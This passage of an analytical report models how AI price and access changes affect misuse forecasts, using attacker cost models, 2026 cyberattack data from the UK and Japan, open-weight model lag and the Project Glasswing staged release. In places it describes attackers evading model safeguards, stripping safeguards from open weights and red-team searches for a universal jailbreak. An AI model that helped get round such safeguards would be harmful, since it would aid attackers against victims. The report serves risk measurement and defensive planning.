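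For a new use, the forecaster can at least calculate how often it would have to be flagged to change the forecast. Suppose it will make up 5% of all use in the example and the other segments shrink in proportion, so that they contribute 32.3 flags per 100,000. For the total to double to 68, the new use would have to produce about 714 flags per 100,000, or 1 in 140. A trial of about 420 uses with no flags would rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, provided the people in the trial use the product as later customers will.

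## Estimating misuse when attackers respond to cost

Deliberate misuse needs its own model because attackers, unlike ordinary users, choose whether to attack, whom to attack and which tool to use. Cheaper AI can change each of these choices. An elasticity measured on paying customers doesn't measure these choices, and a sample of ordinary conversations contains few attackers. The models in this section come from cybercrime because most of the evidence does.

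### Attackers, attempts, success and harm

SaferAI, an organisation that works on measuring AI risk, led the most detailed attempt to put numbers on AI-assisted cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use a version of the accounting identity:

**Expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × harm per success**

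They built nine models, each for one combination of attacker, target and type of attack. The attackers range from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to the most capable states, which spy on governments and defence companies. Two models, one for small companies and one for large, cover ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment.

For each scenario, the researchers first estimated the four factors assuming attackers get little or no help from AI. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a given task from one of two hacking benchmarks. Harder tasks represent more capable AI, so a forecaster can use a new model's benchmark score to estimate harm.

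Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For all nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play the roles of five invented experts.

With the best AI of October 2025, expected harm was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for fraudulent emails from amateurs. Expected harm was lower for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. These decreases are probably partly an artefact, because the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average when the baseline includes a few very large losses. Expected harm rose further when the AI could solve the hardest tasks. No factor was the main cause across all the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the largest contributor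 in any of them.

In the scenario that both the language model and the human experts assessed, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the experts'. The experts also disagreed more with each other about quantities than about probabilities. One reason may be that quantities, unlike probabilities, have no fixed upper limit.

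Disagreements about quantities matter more because the model multiplies three quantities together. If one estimator is 70% below another on all three, its total is about 1/37 as large. The human experts expected much larger increases in total harm, in some cases more than ten times larger. Neither group has a record of being right about this, so it is best to treat the gap as part of the uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

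The models do include some responses. The numbers of attackers and attempts can rise with AI's capability, and comparing the paired scenarios shows whether criminals move on to larger targets. The ransomware scenarios showed little sign of this, since most of the added attackers targeted small companies.

A forecast based only on benchmark scores would predict about the same number of attackers for two models with similar scores, even if one cost far more to use. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on the institute's short hacking tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as V4-Pro at $0.28.

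Murray and colleagues also leave out defenders' reactions and assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities. Both choices raise the totals, while the language model's cautious estimates of quantities probably lower them, so it isn't clear whether the totals are too high or too low.

### When an attack is worth its cost

Cost comes in explicitly in a simple model by Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. They consider criminals who want money, and define the value of an attack as:

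**Value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of preparing the attack**

A criminal who only wants money carries out an attack if it is profitable and no other attack would be more profitable. This explains why criminals have mostly ignored software with few users. Attacking a program with 10,000 users probably costs less than attacking one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so attacking the smaller program may not be profitable. If AI lowers the cost of preparing an attack, less popular programs become worth attacking.

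The same reasoning applies to attacks on individual companies, where the condition is:

**Attack if probability of success × takings > cost of an attempt**

Suppose 2% of attempts succeed, and there are three sizes of company. All the figures are invented.

| Companies | Number | Takings per success | Expected takings per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,000 | $2 million | $40,000 |
| Medium | 20,000 | $100,000 | $2,000 |
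| Small | 500,000 | $5,000 | $100 |

At $5,000 per attempt, only large companies are worth attacking. If criminals attack each of them once a year, 20 attacks succeed. Halving the cost to $2,500 doesn't change that number. But at $1,500, medium-sized companies become worth attacking too, and the number of successful attacks rises to 420. A forecaster who measured only the response to the cut from $5,000 to $2,500 would wrongly conclude that criminals don't react to cost.

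The criminals' takings only double, from $40 million to $80 million, because the new victims are smaller. Multiplying the 420 attacks by the old average of $2 million would give $840 million, more than ten times the correct figure. A forecast of misuse therefore has to adjust the severity of attacks as well as their number.

Real companies and criminals vary more than this, so the increase would be less abrupt. But many organisations may be close to such a threshold. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes some that spend little on security because they assume attackers have too little to gain from them. It warns that AI will undermine that assumption by making each additional attack cheaper.

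Lower token prices may also help criminals more than they help businesses. In the earlier example of a $3 attempt that cost $20 to check, a 90% price cut lowered the cost of an accepted result by only 12%. Criminals can often skip the checking. As Carlini and colleagues point out, if 10% of attempts fail because the AI imagined a weakness that isn't there, the criminal loses only about 10% of the value. Without the $20 check, the same price cut would lower the cost of each success from $6 to 60 cents.

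Some attacks were still too expensive when Carlini and colleagues wrote. They had AI models search half a million old emails from the energy company Enron for passwords, which cost $60 to $100 with the cheapest services, compared with $1.50 for conventional software. The AI found about twice as many passwords, so the extra cost was worthwhile only if a password was worth more than 40 cents. That threshold falls whenever tokens get cheaper. But Carlini and colleagues assumed that weeding out false results cost nothing, and a forecaster can't use a break-even value to work out what criminals earn from a password. Figures for the other terms in the profit condition are just as hard to find, because criminals don't publish their finances.

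### Why attacks stop at their present number

In the example, criminals attack every company that is worth attacking. In practice, they may run out of something else before they run out of worthwhile targets. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Attack Chain Analyses* starts with the question of why there are, say, 1,000 attacks of some kind each week and not 2,000.

One possible answer is a rate-limiting step, a part of the attack that gets harder the more often criminals do it. They may run out of vulnerable companies, for example. Another is a thermostatic effect, in which more attacks provoke a reaction that holds them down, such as arrests, sanctions or greater wariness among victims.

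The institute concludes that an advance in AI will greatly increase attacks only if it helps with every rate-limiting step, no important thermostatic effect applies, and defenders don't benefit as much. Automating a step that isn't rate-limiting makes little difference. In the example, if criminals could collect and launder money from only 100 victims a year, cutting the cost to $1,500 would raise successful attacks from 20 to 100 rather than 420.

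This leads to different forecasts for similar crimes. The institute expects little growth in generic attacks that flood a website with traffic to put it out of action, because they depend on a supply of hijacked computers and on profitable, unprotected victims. It expects more growth in floods tailored to a particular site, because the tailoring used to take a lot of human work.

Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* expects authorities to step up detection and prosecution only if things get much worse, so this thermostatic effect may come late. AI could also bring in attackers who care less about retaliation than today's do, which would weaken the effect just when it is needed.

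The approach predicts the direction of change but not its size. Its conditions are also stricter than they need to be, because AI that eases a bottleneck without removing it could still double the number of attacks. I would use the approach to check the SaferAI method. If an expert predicts ten times as many attempts, the forecaster can ask where ten times as many victims, hijacked computers or money launderers would come from.

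### What happened in autumn 2026

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, attackers had combined automated security-testing tools with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. They could now work faster and more persistently at low cost, though they exploited the same kinds of weakness as before.

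That is close to what the profit condition predicts. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that the rise coincided with the release of free automated testing tools. The NCSC's emphasis on speed and persistence also suggests more attempts per attacker, a factor that never ranked first in the SaferAI estimates. But the reports don't give the number of attacks, so they can't show how much of the rise came from new attackers and how much from existing attackers doing more.

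In 2025 the NCSC predicted that by 2027 AI would almost certainly increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. The volume of attacks did rise, but UA.News reports that attackers mostly exploited other weaknesses, which organisations had let build up over years.

The NCSC supported victims in 337 incidents in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025) gives 429 incidents for the year before, nearly half of them nationally significant. If the NCSC counted the same way in both years, nationally significant incidents fell by more than half, even though AI became much better at hacking in that time.

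So greater capability didn't quickly lead to more serious attacks. The fall may have happened because criminals turned to smaller victims, whose losses rarely count as nationally significant, or because most attackers couldn't use the best models until cheap alternatives appeared. Both explanations are guesses, but a forecast based on capability alone would have missed the fall.

Japan has better monthly data. Its privacy regulator collects reports of personal data breaches from businesses other than financial and telecommunications firms. Jiji Press' *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* gives fewer than 200 reports a month through June, then 212 in July, 235 in August, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. *Double Trouble*, published by Nippon.com, puts the total since 1 April at 2,094, which leaves 514 for April to June, or about 171 a month.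 The daily rate in those 16 days of October was about nine times the April to June rate.

At September's rate, those 16 days would have brought about 160 reports, so roughly 670 need further explanation, and AI is one candidate. *Double Trouble* notes that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, while Jiji Press' *Japan Firms Increasingly Targeted by Cyberattacks* suggests only that AI may be contributing. Neither gives the number of cases in which investigators found evidence of AI use.

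Other explanations are possible. One attack on a cloud provider can lead many of its customers to file separate reports, so 830 reports may represent far fewer attacks. Companies must report within days of discovering a breach, but the breach may have happened long before. News of other breaches could also have prompted companies to check their own systems.

A separate count suggests a smaller rise. TRT Haber's *Financial Times: Japon şirketlerine yönelik veri ihlalleri artış gösteriyor* reports that MM Research Institute, a Japanese research company, recorded 193 incidents in October, 2.4 times as many as in September. The regulator's reports would have risen about 5.3-fold if they had continued at the same pace to the end of the month.

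According to David Gibson, an analyst at MST Financial cited by TRT Haber, Japan had about half as many reported cases per person as the United States from January to September, but 43% more in October. Criminals can use the same AI tools against both countries, so cheaper AI doesn't by itself explain why Japan's rate changed so much more. Japanese companies may have been almost worth attacking before, like the medium-sized companies in the example. A breach at a widely used Japanese supplier could also produce this pattern.

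Comparing crimes that AI makes easier with crimes that it doesn't would help show whether AI caused the rise. If it did, generic traffic floods, which still depend on hijacked computers, should have increased much less than automated searches for weak systems. Until someone makes that comparison, the autumn figures are good evidence of a sudden rise in reported breaches and moderate evidence that cheap AI contributed to it, but they are too weak for estimating an elasticity.

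The figures also don't show whether attackers moved to smaller targets. British ministers warned in April that attackers would target ordinary companies of every size, according to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*. Of Japan's 830 reports, 588 affected fewer than 100,000 people, but without the same breakdown for spring, we can't tell whether that share has grown.

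### How defenders change the forecast

Murray and colleagues left defenders out because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. That omission may be reasonable for a few months, but over a year it can make a forecast much too high.

Suppose better security halves the success rate in the example to 1%. The expected takings from attacking a medium-sized company fall to $1,000, which is less than the $1,500 cost of an attempt. Criminals stop attacking these companies, and only 10 attacks a year succeed, all against large ones. A modest improvement in security can therefore have a large effect if it makes a whole group of targets unprofitable again.

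Most of the uncertainty is then about how quickly companies improve their security. If they take three months, there will be about 110 successful attacks in the first year. That rises to about 215 if they take six months, 320 if they take nine, and 420 if they never do.

There are reasons to expect defenders to respond late but eventually succeed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* suggests that weakly defended organisations may invest more, but probably not before the threat has grown. Japan's government promised emergency countermeasures only after the October surge. But the weaknesses the NCSC describes are simple, and established security practices still work against them. According to FutureScot, the NCSC is also planning Cyber Shield, a national system of AI-powered defences.

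Some defensive work also helps attackers, as when a software company publishes a fix that reveals the original flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. If an attacker had no other costs and earned $1 per victim, such an attack would break even at about 1,000 victims. The benefit of a fix is therefore likely to depend on how quickly it reaches users.

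Protecting some companies may also just divert criminals to others. Suppose again that criminals can handle only 100 victims a year, so that after the 20 large companies they need 80 medium-sized ones. At a 2% success rate, that takes 4,000 attempts, and there are 20,000 medium-sized companies. If half of them became impossible to attack, criminals could still find 80 victims among the other 10,000, so the total number of victims wouldn't change.

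### Switching to open-weight models

Developers of closed models can refuse requests, monitor use and ban accounts. How much misuse this prevents depends on what attackers would use instead:

**Misuse prevented = misuse with the restricted model − misuse with the best available alternative**

Suppose a closed model would lower the cost of an attempt to $1,500. If an unrestricted open-weight model lowers it to $1,900, medium-sized companies are worth attacking with either model, so restricting the closed one prevents no attacks. If the open-weight model leaves the cost at $2,500, the restriction prevents 400 successful attacks a year until a better open-weight model brings the cost below $2,000.

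Lisk found that ordinary OpenRouter customers hardly ever switch between closed and open-weight models when prices change slightly. Forecasters shouldn't apply that result to criminals, because losing access to a model is very different from paying 1% more for it.

The length of the delay therefore matters. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026, based on GLM-5.3's score on an index of cybersecurity benchmarks. AISI's estimate for the previous version, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated about four months for GLM-5.3, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

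These estimates differ partly because they rely on different tests. Epoch AI's index mostly measures how well a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack, which is only part of a crime. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored higher than two leading American models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of finding known weaknesses, but lower than both on a test of building working attacks. GLM-5.3 did much worse on longer simulated attacks, completing 3 of 13 scenarios in tests by the security company Irregular. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate, somewhat different set. A forecaster should use the delay for the kind of attack in question, and it may be longer for complex attacks than for simple ones.

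Delaying public access to a capable hacking model prevents more attacks if defenders use the time to improve their security. In the example, a six-month delay by itself prevents about 200 successful attacks. If companies also halve the success rate during those six months, medium-sized companies are no longer worth attacking when the alternative arrives, and the restriction has prevented the whole increase. This is the main argument for staged release, in which defenders get a model before the public does. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that progress in open-weight models has made the dispute about restricting Anthropic's most capable hacking model moot, but that claim is too strong if defenders use the delay well.

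The delay also suggests a correction to the SaferAI models, which assume full access. That assumption is roughly right for a capability that open-weight models already have, since users can remove the safeguards, but too pessimistic for one that only the newest closed models have. A forecaster could enter the best open-weight model's benchmark score for a low estimate and the best closed model's score for a high one. The true value is probably in between, because some attackers use closed models through resellers or by evading safeguards.

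In a 2025 survey on biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems. It fell back to 0.4% if such AI also stayed proprietary, with strong safeguards, and companies selling synthetic DNA had to screen their orders.

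The 1.5% is therefore the closer equivalent of the SaferAI estimates, and the 0.4% applies only while both protections hold. An equally capable open-weight model would remove one of them. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, and warned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. Screening DNA orders would still work, because it doesn't depend on which model a customer has used.

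## Planning with the forecast

Improving a forecast is worth the effort only if it would lead someone to act differently. The earlier two-segment example gave three forecasts of monthly incidents next year: 2,900 if nothing changes, 3,450 if use grows but the mix stays the same, and 4,990 if the riskier segment grows faster. If one reviewer can handle 100 incidents a month, the company needs 29, 35 or 50 reviewers.

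A company that hires 35 and gets 4,990 incidents falls behind by 1,490 a month, so after six months nearly 9,000 are waiting. One that hires 50 and gets 3,450 pays 15 people it doesn't need. These mistakes rarely cost the same. Suppose a reviewer costs $8,000 a month and each incident that nobody reviews costs $500. Hiring one reviewer too few then causes $50,000 of harm and saves $8,000 in pay, a net loss of $42,000, while hiring one too many wastes $8,000. The newsvendor rule, a standard result from inventory planning, says how safe to be:

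**Target chance of having enough staff = cost of one too few ÷ (cost of one too few + cost of one too many)**

The ratio is 42,000 ÷ 50,000, or 84%, so the company should hire enough people for all but the worst 16% of outcomes. To do that, it needs the forecaster to give a range as well as a central estimate.

### Finding the assumption that matters

Suppose the company already has 35 reviewers. Training takes months, so it must decide now whether to hire a second team of 15, though it can add more people later. It needs the second team if incidents exceed 3,500 a month.

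In the central forecast, segment A's use grows by 10%. Segment B pays by the token. Its use doubles because the price falls to half of what the trend assumes and the elasticity is −1, the middle of the long-run range. The forecaster then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Central value | Range tested | Incidents a month | Reviewers | Point at which 35 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
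| Elasticity in segment B | −1.0 | −0.5 to −1.5 | 3,818 to 6,647 | 39 to 67 | Weaker than −0.33 |
| Growth of segment A | 10% | 0% to 50% | 4,900 to 5,350 | 49 to 54 | None |
| Incidence in both segments | Today's rates | 1.5 times lower to 1.5 times higher | 3,327 to 7,485 | 34 to 75 | 30% lower |

The number of reviewers depends heavily on the elasticity, but the company needs the second team at every elasticity in the range. Segment A's growth can't change that decision, because segment B alone would produce 4,000 incidents. If the incidence rate were 30% lower, however, the second team would be unnecessary. An error that large is plausible, since OpenAI's simulations of its models before release had a median error of 1.5-fold.

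So the company should spend its research budget on incidence in segment B, where the rate would have to be about 12.6 per 100,000 uses instead of 20. A sample of 500,000 uses would contain about 100 incidents at the higher rate and 63 at the lower one. Chance alone would typically move either count by no more than about 10, so the sample would be large enough to distinguish the two rates. It would measure only today's incidence, so the forecaster would still have to allow for changes during the year.

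A company with 80 reviewers has enough for every row of the table, so the fixed-behaviour forecast is sufficient for its staffing decision if no plausible combination of assumptions requires more. Changing one assumption at a time misses these combinations. For example, a strong price response together with high incidence would produce about 9,970 incidents, enough work for 100 reviewers. If that combination is plausible, the responsive forecast still matters for staffing.

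Adding reviewers doesn't help if the next step is already full. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, describes using Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for security flaws. The model flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical in severity. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 at that severity. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to write fixes. Extra reviewers would mainly have lengthened the maintainers' queue, so a capacity plan should count problems resolved as well as problems reviewed.

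### Price, limits and access as choices

A developer sets the prices and access rules that an outside forecaster has to predict, so it can compare forecasts for different options before choosing one. A price cut raises use and safeguards lower the rate of incidents, while a usage limit affects only heavy users. If 90 people make 10 requests each and another 10 make 500 each, a limit of 250 requests per person cuts total use by 42% without affecting the 90. Whether incidents fall by as much depends on how many of them heavy users cause.

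A developer can set the number of users directly by restricting access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's original announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. After using their free credits, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

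On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards good enough for a general release. One week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. The move from restricted to general access took less than three months, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A forecaster who relied on the 2 June statement for timing would have predicted many more months of restricted access.

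Fable came with separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Fable cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. At an elasticity of −1, that price cut would multiply existing customers' use by 2.5. Opening the model to the public was a much bigger change, and price elasticity doesn't describe it, because most of the new users couldn't have bought Mythos Preview at any price.

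Anthropic expected demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict", so it staged access for subscribers. They could use Fable at no extra cost until 22 June and would then have to buy credits until Anthropic had enough computing capacity. A trial like this gives the developer data on actual use before it commits itself. But the data may be misleading, because people who expect to lose free access have a reason to use the model while they can. Ramp found that uptake among businesses was slower than expected.

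The staging plan didn't last. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, reports that from 20 July Anthropic included the model in its more expensive plans, at half the usual limits. Willison attributes this to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning that few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without the company's best model. If that is right, a forecaster should give some probability to competitors forcing a company to change its announced limits.

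### What a delay buys

Fable's general release came nine weeks after the restricted release of Mythos Preview. Open-weight models take roughly four to seven months to catch up at hacking, so most attackers probably had no equivalent model during those weeks. Fable's safeguards may have extended that period. People spent over 1,000 hours looking for weaknesses in them without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

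Defenders used the time with mixed success. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Open-source projects moved more slowly. Based on the share of the model's findings that reviewers had confirmed, an estimated 3,900 or slightly fewer of the flagged flaws were real and serious, and maintainers had fixed about 2% of them by 22 May. If attackers had obtained an equally capable, unrestricted model that day, they could have searched for the unfixed flaws.

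Anthropic expected many more fixes within its 90-day disclosure period and thought it had missed some that maintainers made without announcing them. But if the pace had stayed at 75 fixes every six weeks, maintainers would have fixed about 325 flaws, or 8%, during a six-month delay. Doubling the number of people who write fixes would achieve as much as doubling the delay. Companies that own their code can move much faster. Anthropic's business customers fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a model that was already public, so a short delay probably helped them more than it helped volunteers.

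The suspension of Anthropic's Fable provides some evidence of what legitimate users do when they lose access. Anthropic suspended Fable on 12 June to comply with American export controls and restored it on 1 July, according to Willison (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government had cited security concerns. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) found that Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's traffic fell from 20.7% to 17.6% over those weeks, while the share of Z.ai's GLM models rose from zero to 6.7%, and concluded that GLM had taken Anthropic's customers.

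The figures don't support that conclusion very well. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in the week after the suspension, at about a tenth of Fable's price, and would have gained users anyway. GLM's starting share also can't have been zero, since the same analysis counts about 63 billion tokens a day for the previous version, nearly 2% of the total. Anthropic's traffic fell only 5%, from 5.95 trillion tokens a week to 5.63 trillion, which was still about 23% more than in the week before Fable's release. Most of Anthropic's customers seem to have stayed and used its other models, although the totals don't show who left and who joined.

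None of this shows where attackers went. To learn what a delay bought, somebody would need to measure four things.

1. **When an alternative arrived.** Testers would run each new open-weight and competing model on the same attack tasks, at the same budget, and record the first to match the restricted model.
2. **How many fixes reached users.** The number of flaws found says little by itself.
3. **What blocked attackers did next.** One developer sees only the account it bans. Several developers would have to compare records to find out whether the same person then used another service.
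4. **What would have happened without the early access.** Anthropic couldn't search every project at once, so it could have drawn part of the order by lot. Later attacks on the first projects could then be compared with attacks on those that had to wait.

The last measurement is the most informative, and the easiest to lose, because someone has to draw the lots before the search begins.

### Electricity and data centres

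Infrastructure planners work with longer delays. A data centre can open in two or three years, but power stations and grid connections usually take longer. In 2025 the International Energy Agency (IEA) published several cases for how much electricity all data centres will use in 2035. The Base Case figure comes from the IEA's summary, and the others come from its *Energy demand from AI*.

| Case | Main assumption | Terawatt-hours in 2035 |
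|---|---|---|
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, with local bottlenecks | About 700 |
| High Efficiency | Base Case demand, with less energy for each unit of service | About 970 |
| Base Case | Central projection | About 1,200 |
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption, with fewer supply problems | Over 1,700 |

The High Efficiency Case holds demand for AI and other digital services fixed, so it has no rebound. In reality, more efficient data centres could lower prices and raise use. If the price falls in the same proportion as energy per unit of service, then:

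**Electricity = Base Case × (energy per unit ÷ Base Case energy per unit)^(1 + elasticity)**

Energy per unit in the High Efficiency Case is about 81% of the Base Case level. An elasticity of −0.5 would raise electricity use from 970 to about 1,080 terawatt-hours. At −1, the rebound would cancel the whole saving, and at −1.5, electricity use would reach about 1,330 terawatt-hours, more than in the Base Case.

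Those figures assume that efficiency lowers the whole price. Software that needs less computing may do that, because it saves chips as well as power, but better cooling lowers only the electricity bill. If electricity makes up 10% of the price, the same saving cuts the price by about 2%, and total use after the rebound is between 980 and 1,000 terawatt-hours. A planner therefore has to know where the efficiency comes from before choosing an elasticity.

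Even the largest rebound considered here adds 360 terawatt-hours, while the gap between Headwinds and Lift-Off is about 1,000. A region with 1% of the world's data-centre load would have an average demand of 0.8 gigawatts under Headwinds and 1.9 under Lift-Off. Uncertainty about adoption therefore matters more to the region's planner than the rebound does. The planner could secure land and permits for the high case but order equipment for the central one.

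Holding demand fixed can be a much worse assumption when efficiency changes quickly. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an update from April 2026, estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. With constant use, electricity for AI would have fallen by 90% in 2025, but AI-focused data centres used 50% more. If all their electricity had gone to such tasks, the amount of work would have risen about 15-fold, while major providers reported only three times as many users. Training also uses electricity, so 15-fold is only a rough figure, but heavier uses such as video and agents clearly matter, and some need hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text reply. The totals don't show how much of this growth came from lower prices and how much from new abilities.

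Supply also limits what users can do:

**Actual use = whichever is smaller, demand or capacity**

The IEA's central projection for 2030 barely changed between the two publications, from 945 to 950 terawatt-hours, despite a surge in investment. Shortages of chips, memory and grid connections made the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely. When capacity is full, a stronger response to price leads to higher prices or tighter limits rather than more use, and the mix of users shifts towards whoever gets priority.

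Lenders need a forecast of revenue, which can fall even when a price cut raises use. Roytburg reports that Morgan Stanley considers up to $300 billion of data-centre bonds vulnerable if token prices stay weak, and Ramp warned in September that growth in volume might not make up for lower prices. A forecast of higher use and lower revenue could lead a safety team to hire and a lender to lend less.

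### When a forecast changes what it predicts

People read forecasts and act on them. Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave this problem the name performative prediction in a 2020 paper on machine learning. A simple version has one extra term. Suppose there will be 4,990 incidents a month if nobody publishes a warning, and companies take precautions that prevent 25 incidents for every 100 in the published forecast:

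**Actual incidents = 4,990 − 0.25 × published forecast**

If the forecaster publishes a forecast of 4,990 incidents, companies prevent about 1,250 of them and 3,740 occur. The forecast then looks a third too high, even though 4,990 incidents would have occurred if it had not been published.

The forecaster could instead publish a number that remains correct after people react to it, which here is 4,990 ÷ 1.25, or 3,992. That forecast would be perfectly accurate, but it would lead to about 250 more incidents a month than publishing 4,990, because people take fewer precautions after a milder warning. Accuracy therefore shouldn't be a warning's only aim. It is better to publish two conditional forecasts, about 4,990 incidents a month without new precautions and 3,740 with them, and to describe the precautions.

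Anthropic's warnings about hacking may have led other organisations to take precautions. Its May report says that Project Glasswing had already "spurred many other organizations" to check their own code with public models. If attacks on those organisations later rise less than Anthropic feared, these checks could be the reason.

When predicted incidents don't happen, a forecaster can always claim that the warning led people to take precautions. A forecaster who wants to make this claim should write down beforehand which precautions would reduce the number of incidents, and by how much, then check whether people took them. If companies took no precautions and the incidents still didn't happen, the forecast was wrong.

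Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. The IEA notes that the growth of data centres depends on investors' expectations of returns. A forecast of high demand could attract investment in more data centres, and the extra capacity could then lower prices and raise use. If the forecast then proved accurate, that would be weak evidence that the forecaster had understood demand.

### Reviewing the forecast

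A review starts before release, while nobody knows the result. The forecaster should record:

- expected use in each segment, with the price path, access rules and usage limits behind it;
- incidence and severity in each segment, and how someone will measure them;
- a range for each number, and the decision that depends on it;
- definitions that an outsider could apply.

Forecasters can easily neglect to define their terms precisely enough to score a prediction. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models of Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. To score that prediction, someone has to decide how many companies count as "many" and which test a model must pass to count as in that class.

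After release, the forecaster replaces the predicted values with the observed ones, one at a time. Suppose the forecast was 99 million uses in segment A and 20 million in B, with the usual rates of 1 and 20 incidents per 100,000 uses and an average cost of $500 per incident. The actual figures are 100 million and 30 million uses, rates of 1 and 15, and an average cost of $600.

| Values used | Incidents | Harm | Error from this step |
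|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 4,990 | $2.50 million | |
| Observed total use, forecast mix | 5,451 | $2.73 million | Volume: +$0.23 million |
| Observed mix | 7,000 | $3.50 million | Mix: +$0.77 million |
| Observed incidence | 5,500 | $2.75 million | Incidence: −$0.75 million |
| Observed severity | 5,500 | $3.30 million | Severity: +$0.55 million |

Segment B was 50% larger than expected, but the number of incidents was only 10% above the forecast because a lower incidence offset most of the effect. If B keeps growing and the incidence stops falling, next year's forecast will be far too low.

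The order of the steps affects how much is attributed to each one. Replacing incidence first would attribute −$0.50 million to it instead of −$0.75 million, because the lower rate would then apply to fewer uses. The forecaster should fix the order in advance, so that nobody can choose the one that makes their part of the forecast look best.

The forecaster can set triggers, which are observations that require revising the forecast as soon as they occur, without waiting for the annual review. The company with two segments might use the following triggers.

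| What to watch | Trigger | What to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Segment B's use after three months | Over 14 million uses a month, compared with 11.9 million expected | Growth and staffing |
| Price that segment B pays | More than 25% from the assumed path | Use, through the elasticity |
| Incidence in samples from B | Below 13 or above 30 per 100,000, twice in a row | Incidence and staffing |
| Access | A new default model, a suspension, or an equally capable open-weight model | The segments themselves |
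| Severity | Any single loss over $1 million | Average severity, after checking for new kinds of task |

If segment B had 14 million uses after three months, it would be on course for 38 million by the end of the year. The company would then have about 8,700 incidents a month and need 87 reviewers. A hiring trigger based on the number of incidents would go off later, when the reviewers were already falling behind. Since training takes months, the company should check segment B's use every week and base the trigger on that instead.
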